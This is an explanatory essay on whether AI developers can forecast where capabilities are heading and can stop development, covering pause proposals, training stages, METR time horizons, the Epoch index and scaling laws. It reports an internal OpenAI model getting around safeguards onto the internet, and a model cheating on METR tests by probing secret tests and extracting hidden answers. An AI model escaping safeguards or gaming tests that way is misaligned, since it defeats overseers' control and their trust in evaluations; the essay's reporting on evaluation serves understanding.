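# Can AI developers tell where capabilities are heading, and can they stop?

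## What the claim says, and who makes or rejects it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Their models answer questions, write software, operate computers and, increasingly, carry out research. Critics of these companies have argued for some years that nobody, including the developers, knows what the technology will become or whether it will do more good than harm, and that nobody could stop it if it did more harm.

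Whether AI developers can tell where capabilities are heading and whether they can stop are separate questions, though people often treat the answer to one as if it followed from the other. Astronomers can predict an eclipse but can't prevent it, and a driver can brake on a road he has never seen.

### The charge in its makers' words

The best-known version is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter described a race to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors. If the labs would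 not agree to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. Other AI development could continue. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's page.

The letter supports less of the charge than people usually assume. Its signatories thought the models were unpredictable and hard to control, but they clearly thought that someone could stop the training. They listed human cloning and the editing of inherited human genes among the technologies that societies had already put on hold. Tamlyn Hunt, a researcher on consciousness who signed the letter, made the same distinction in a Scientific American opinion piece, *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*. He argued that nobody will be able to switch off a superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans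 in nearly every field), because it will have foreseen every attempt. He also wrote that training such models takes massive server farms and a great deal of energy, and that governments can shut those farms down. These points are consistent, because governments could act before companies had used the server farms to build a superintelligence.

Developers did not pause, and they went on to train models well beyond GPT-4. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, according to Hot Air's *Does artificial intelligence doom us all?* (2023). Within a few months, hundreds of AI researchers and others signed a second, shorter statement, which The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans* described as a warning about the "risk of extinction". In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went beyond a pause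 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the 2023 letter.

By 2026 people inside the companies were using similar language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that September in his essay *An Alien Mind* that he feared "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told CNN in June that he was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They found it hard to predict how much automating AI research would speed up progress, and wrote that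 the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools but, as Zvi stressed, did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Clark and the employees complain that the industry as a whole has no brake. That is a narrower claim than "there is no off switch", so a reply to the broader slogan may not address it. For example, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump answering fears about rogue AI by saying that people "always have something to stop them". Trump was talking about a misbehaving robot, and he could be right about that even if the industry has no brake.

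### Seven questions inside two claims

"Nobody knows where this is going" runs together three questions, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

- Is capability rising, and how fast? Researchers answer this by measurement. They choose a measure, score the best systems on it over the years and plot the result, which gives a capability curve.
- Which abilities come next? This takes a forecast, and a smooth curve does not supply one. A person can know that next year's models will score higher on average without knowing whether they will be able to design a virus.
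- Are the new abilities good or bad on balance? No measurement settles this alone, because it depends on who uses the ability, what defences exist and what people value.

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. The capability is fairly well established, but whether it does more good than harm is an open question, because the disclosure told cryptographers about a weakness while there is time to respond and also told anyone who wants to break the encryption.

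"Nobody can stop it" breaks into four questions.

- Can an operator stop a model that is running?
- Can one company stop its own training, testing or release for a time? The usual word for this is a pause.
- Can anyone slow or stop every company at once? To slow them all without ending development is pacing; an enforced stop that binds every developer is a halt.
- Can anyone withdraw a model that its developer has already released?

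The word "can" is also ambiguous. A company may have full technical control over its own training run and still feel unable to stop it because its rivals would keep going. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the view among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* extends the argument to countries, saying that as long as one participant is committed to racing, the rest believe they cannot risk stopping. Agreements or laws can change these incentives. The problem would be much worse if developers were technically unable to stop.

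### How a frontier model is made, and where someone could stop

Building a frontier model starts with huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres and a huge amount of text, computer code and images. At this stage, no model exists that could misbehave or be copied. A government can restrict sales of the chips, and a company can choose not to buy them or not to use them to build a frontier model.

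The model is a mathematical network whose behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are many billions of adjustable numbers initially set at random. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, gives those numbers useful values. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in sequence. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and it repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Abilities such as translation and programming form because they help the model predict the next token, and no engineer writes them in. Keep The Future Human describes AI as "grown rather than designed" for this reason, and the complaint that makers cannot predict their own products comes from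 the same fact.

A model's training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train it. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so ten thousand of them running for a hundred days could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Real runs achieve less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The scale of training also matters for stopping, because so much arithmetic requires a large, power-hungry site that is hard to hide.

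A developer can cancel or postpone a pretraining run without asking anyone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of its next run by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027.

A newly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training makes it usable. Human raters or other models score its answers, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and an automatic checker rewards success. Pachocki traces current "reasoning" models to results from mid-2023 that persuaded him and his colleagues that they could scale up training of this kind, so that a pretrained model learns to write out its own intermediate steps before it answers.

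Developers can also stop during post-training and testing, but the risks are different at this stage because models often have tools and can act. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and onto the internet before any customer had seen it, and the company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. A check that applies only at release comes too late to prevent such an event.

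Developers and outsiders then test the model, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the better known is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to compare human and machine reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on it, and the company's o3, first shown in December 2024, scored 75.7%, according to Live Science's *AI is entering an 'unprecedented regime'*. It is debatable how much these scores imply about anything other than the puzzles.

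The next stage is internal use, which outsiders tend to overlook. Employees use a new model before the public can, above all to build its successor. By mid-2026, Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributions at Anthropic, according to company figures reported by Quartz. If AI systems come to build better successors, which build better ones in turn, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and it could run for some time inside a company that had released nothing. Anthropic has therefore also tried pausing at this stage. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

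Whether a model's release can be undone depends on who holds the weights. Most frontier companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, which they can cut off. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, then restored them. Even so, a model in service runs as many copies on many machines, so Scribner's point that there is "no single plug to pull" applies to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them.

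### Four positions

Some people accept nearly all of the claim. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, sees no chance that anyone will stop the development of AI. In the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he said his only hope is that people work out how to build a superintelligence that is benevolent and does not want to be rid of them. Ben Goertzel, who runs a company that hopes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across the board), told Live Science that on a purely scientific view "we have no idea" what will follow its arrival. He also considers its arrival inevitable and is cheerful about it, reasoning that an athlete does better by not dwelling on a fall. Hinton is less fatalistic than his podcast remark suggests. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from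 Common Dreams, cites his warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, which implies that he thinks action could still make a difference.

A second group holds that development is dangerous but that people can control its direction and pace. Its most prominent member is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping both infeasible and undesirable, holds that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and wants legislation to slow development during its most dangerous period. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks here for himself, is more alarmed than any of them. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*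 (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build as fast and easily as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now so that they have a working way to slow down later. Critics most often question this group's motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but small firms cannot.

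Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, think that governments could and should stop any AI development that could lead to superintelligence. They argue for an international treaty against it, which Soares wants states to back with military force, The Spectator reported. Their colleague Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build something far smarter than all humans, that nobody knows how to do that safely, and that with present methods it would go catastrophically wrong. This group agrees that developers can't tell where capabilities are heading, and treats that as grounds for rejecting the claim that they can't stop. The forum essay *Stop AI Now* adds that the rate of progress already jumped once, when deep learning drew in far more money and hardware, and could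 jump again, perhaps too quickly for anyone to react. If people wait until they need a way to stop development before creating one, it may come too late.

The remaining position is that AI is an important but ordinary technology, whose effects will arrive only as fast as firms, professions and public bodies change how they work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are its best-known defenders. On this view, it matters much less whether anyone can switch AI off, because there will be time to notice harm and correct it. The Washington Post's editorial board, which The Week quoted in *Will AI end humanity?*, wrote in September 2026 that the people closest to AI have no "special knowledge" of what machines that do not yet exist will become. That doubt is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that those machines will be safe. Yann LeCun, formerly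 Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks the fear of an unstoppable takeover is overblown. He worries most about centralised control of AI, because he expects AI to mediate all the information that people receive.

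## How the rise in capability is measured

AI capability has no natural unit of measurement. During training, developers track log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token, but they can't tell from it what work the model can do. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A ten-point gain may be far harder to achieve on one benchmark than on another, and no score can rise above 100%.

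Two organisations have built measures that try to avoid this problem. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index. Most public arguments about how fast AI is improving rely on one of these measures.

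### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

The computation starts with a set of tasks. The version METR used for most of 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar problems. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

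METR pays contractors to do the tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

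Next, the model attempts each task, usually six to eight times. A language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software that gives the model the task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Each attempt either passes or fails.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of task length. In a technical post that March, METR (2026) gave the formula:

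p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model so that the curve matches the observed passes and failures as closely as possible. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For any other success rate p, the horizon is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), or h × (1/4)^(1/β) at 80%.

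For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon h is 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon is roughly 70 minutes by METR's figures, which implies a β of about 0.6. A curve with that slope predicts that the model will complete about 91% of 15-minute tasks and about 40% of 24-hour tasks. Because the 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

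People misread the measure in other ways too. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. It also does not mean that the model can do whatever a person can do in 12 hours, because the contractors who were timed were new to each task, as a new hire would be, and someone who already knew the project could be much quicker. Even within the test, the 50% is an average over very uneven results. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

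### The series since GPT-4

The figures in the table up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from the January release of Time Horizon 1.1, in which METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged task set. METR added the last two models later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
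| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that affects comparisons between the rows. Its curve-fitting software had included a term that penalised large values of β, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, which succeed on most of the available tasks, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore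 probably somewhat high.

The intervals widen sharply towards the bottom of the table. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks.

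On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. In one new test, METR's researchers scored evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

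### How much the doubling time matters

If the horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. METR's January release reports three doubling times, each for a line starting in a different year. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days from 2019, every 130.8 days from 2023 and every 88.6 days from 2024. METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the estimate starting in 2023 and none for the one starting in 2024.

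These differences in doubling time compound quickly. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the horizon a year later would be about 93 hours (more than two working weeks) if it doubled every 88.6 days, 37 hours if it doubled every 130.8 days, and 19 hours (about two and a half working days) if it doubled every 196.5 days.

The estimate for the next model in the series, Opus 4.6, was too uncertain to show which rate was right. The model came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, when the three rates imply horizons of roughly 10, 8 and 7 hours. METR's central estimate was 12 hours, higher than all three, but its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes them all. The apparent sudden acceleration on the chart could equally be a statistical artefact, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Measuring a model's horizon requires some tasks it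 can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. Older models had shorter horizons on the new set (two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%) and newer models had longer ones (GPT-5 rose by 55%), which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The essay *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the original set more harshly, because frontier progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the set had just 14 tasks.

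### Which errors move the level, and which move the rate

In a March post, METR analysed the same data in many other reasonable ways, most of which lowered the 50% horizon of the newest models. In one, it rescored the data as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. This happened because the logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and fitting the curve to those failures flattens all of it.

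Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, which a model might have seen in training, cuts the result for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The scores may well be genuine, but the result still depends heavily on a few tasks.

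The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses by researchers fall within a factor of four. Estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high more often than too low, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. METR roughly calculates that correcting for this would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it is unsure of the size of the correction. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the more fundamental objection that the sample of people was small and biased and the tasks were contrived, and concludes that the chart shows almost nothing of substance.

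Errors in the human task times can shift METR's time horizons a lot without changing how fast the horizons grow. Suppose that METR's contractors all took twice as long as they should have. Every task length and every horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation and found this pattern. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

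Errors that vary with task length can distort the measured growth rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, for example, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a distortion of this kind in the middle of the scale. He re-fitted METR's results for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Some of the steep climb after GPT-4, which began at 3.5 minutes, was probably easier than it looks. The later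 climb from one hour to five was in a range where longer tasks are harder for AI.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon depends on one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on dozens of benchmarks in many subjects, using a method from educational testing. Examiners can compare pupils who sat different papers, provided that enough pupils sat more than one of them. In the same way, Epoch's statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and it expects the AI model's score on that benchmark to be

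1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Software then chooses all the Cs, Ds and slopes together so that the expected scores fit the published ones. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, GPT-4's results on easy tests from 2023 and a current model's results on hard ones are on the same scale. When models get nearly everything right on one benchmark, the index relies on harder ones, so it has no built-in ceiling.

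The units of Epoch AI's capability scale are arbitrary. Epoch set GPT-5's score at 150, and the zero point has no meaning, so only the differences between scores are informative. A model at 150 is not 20% better than one at 125, for example. According to Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and the highest score in September 2026 was 167, by GPT-6 Astra.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. The change came as developers were turning to reasoning models. From GPT-5 to Astra, the score rose about 16 points a year, so the index shows little sign of another acceleration by September 2026.

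Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb for converting points into time horizons, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By this rule, fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months, and eight points a year would mean one every seven or eight months. These rates agree well with METR's recent and long-run trends, respectively. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule came from comparing the two measures on models that METR had already tested. The rule is mainly useful for extrapolating the horizon series to models that METR has not measured.

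Published indices also miss models that a company uses internally but has not released. METR examined some of these models at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and estimated that Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that from public models alone one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

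### How the instruments fail

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer show whether the next model is stronger. This can happen quickly, as it did with part of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems that take experts hours or days. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% in January 2025 to about 25% in October, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. On Tier 4, a separate tier for the hardest problems, the best model solved about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 in September 2026 and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in the problems and cut their number from 50 to 43,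 but those changes are too small to explain a rise of more than 90 points.

By February 2026, less than a month after releasing its enlarged set of tasks, METR (2026) was describing that set, too, as nearly saturated. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for large language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks are exhausted only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours, well within the range the tasks cover. A 95% or 99% horizon would be more useful to anyone who has to rely on these systems, but METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure one accurately, and a few broken tasks could then ruin the result.

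Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that OpenAI's o3 did well on in 2024, puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra twice on the day OpenAI launched it. Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It reached 99.9% with a second harness that let it use OpenAI's features for managing the record of what a model has seen and done. The standard score is fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, while the higher score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers could get out of it. A chart that put one company's 99.9% beside another's standard score would exaggerate the difference in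 the models' abilities, because part of the gap would come from the harness.

METR has found smaller effects of the same kind. When it ran models on the original tasks in two different harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes in the first to 164 in the second, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. These shifts are well within the intervals and small compared with a rise from minutes to hours, but they are large enough to change the ranking of models released a few months apart.

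Cheating caused METR more trouble than either. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in its basic harness (METR, 2026). On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had three options for scoring these attempts.

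If it counted them as failures, its normal practice, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. If it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but few results remained on the long tasks that matter most, and the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

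None of the three is clearly correct. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly if it had tried, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considered none of the numbers robust, so it used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That may well have been right, but METR was relying partly on the same trend to which Sol's result was supposed to add a new data point.

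### Direction, rate and level

Capability is rising, and no plausible error in these measurements would change that conclusion. The time horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, while the disputes are over factors of two or three. The critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years, but objects that the confidence intervals are too wide to rank models over months. It cites METR's results for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which barely separate the two models even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method beyond software, to work such as operating a computer and self-driving, and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed widely.

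The rate is less certain. There is good evidence for a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and for a faster pace since 2024, probably nearer four months. The three-month figure is less certain because it is based on a short run of models and on horizons that the March correction later reduced. Whether the pace quickened again in 2026 remains open. METR no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the newest models, and the ECI does not show an acceleration. Evidence from inside Anthropic does show one, but it covers only one company.

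Level is the weakest of the three, particularly outside the test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents (models that act through tools) complete its researchers' tasks. The success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

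Naam calculates from these data that, at 80% reliability, OpenAI's agents handle tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's handle tasks of nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from capability indices are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Even the four-hour horizon measured for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Some of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since a specialist may finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's contractors need. The rest probably comes from vague instructions, awkward tools and goals that no program can check.

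Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than the charts imply. His numbers support this at 80% reliability, but at lower reliability OpenAI's own figures suggest rapid growth. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Unless researchers had begun to hand over easier work, the length of task that agents could complete at that success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones.

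Even if the rate is right, uncertainty about the level makes it hard to predict when AI will reach a particular ability. If horizons double every four months, ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about five months. A factor of 33, the gap between the extrapolated horizons and the work at OpenAI, shifts it by about 20 months.

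## Predicting a model's training loss

A developer can forecast a frontier model's loss, or next-token prediction error, before training the model, using a fitted formula called a scaling law. Time horizons and capability indices, by contrast, are measurements of finished models.

A loss forecast is more useful the more closely loss tracks a model's abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argued that loss is the best single guide to AI progress and published years of OpenAI's figures in support.

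### How loss is calculated

Of all the probabilities a model assigns at each point in a text, cross-entropy loss takes account only of p, the one it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty for that token is −ln p. It is zero if the model was certain and right, 0.69 if it gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The loss is the average penalty over all T tokens of the text:

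L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Perplexity is e^L, which expresses the loss L on another scale, and log-perplexity is L itself. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10 and a loss of 2.3. Skeptric's *Measuring a Language Model* (2024) describes perplexity as the standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text.

For a loss of L, e^−L is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. A few bad guesses pull this mean down sharply. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% three times and 5% once, its loss is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 44%, even though it predicted three of the four tokens with high confidence. Computer code is often like this, with long predictable stretches and occasional points where the programmer could have written many different things.

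Most pretraining data is used only once, so a model's loss on each new batch is a fair test of how well it predicts new text. Developers also measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can score well on text it has memorised.

### The scaling law and a worked example

The best-known scaling law comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the final losses:

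L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited data. A and B set how large those two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

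The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

which is a typical probability of about 14% on the correct token.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the underlying data from one of the paper's charts and refitted the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, they reported that the original constants fitted the data poorly and that the margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The replication's estimates were E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

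The correction hardly matters for Chinchilla itself, because the new constants give a loss of 1.97. It matters more for larger models, because a formula can fit the available data very well and still be wrong beyond that range. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would need about a hundred times the computation. The original constants give a loss of 1.81 for that model, and the corrected ones give 1.89. The original forecast is slightly below the corrected floor of 1.82, so if the replication is right, no model of this kind could reach it at any size.

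The correction also affects how a developer should spend its money. Under the original constants, limited data added about twice as much to Chinchilla's loss as limited size did, but under the corrected ones the two added about the same amount. The corrected result supports the advice Hoffmann and colleagues had reached by other methods, to increase parameters and data in roughly equal proportion.

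A developer that follows this advice can forecast training loss from compute alone. With the corrected constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

OpenAI put this to practical use in 2023. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company trained a series of small models by the same method it planned to use for GPT-4, none with more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve of the form

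L = c + k/C^g

where C is training compute, c is the floor, and k and g come from the fit. The company then extended the curve to GPT-4's compute and read off the loss. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's partial results, and reported that the finished model's loss matched closely. The test text was OpenAI's own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

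This is good evidence that a developer can extrapolate loss across four orders of magnitude, but it is a single success, reported by the company that made the forecast. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or compute, so nobody outside the company could repeat the calculation. Companies also have less reason to publish forecasts that fail.

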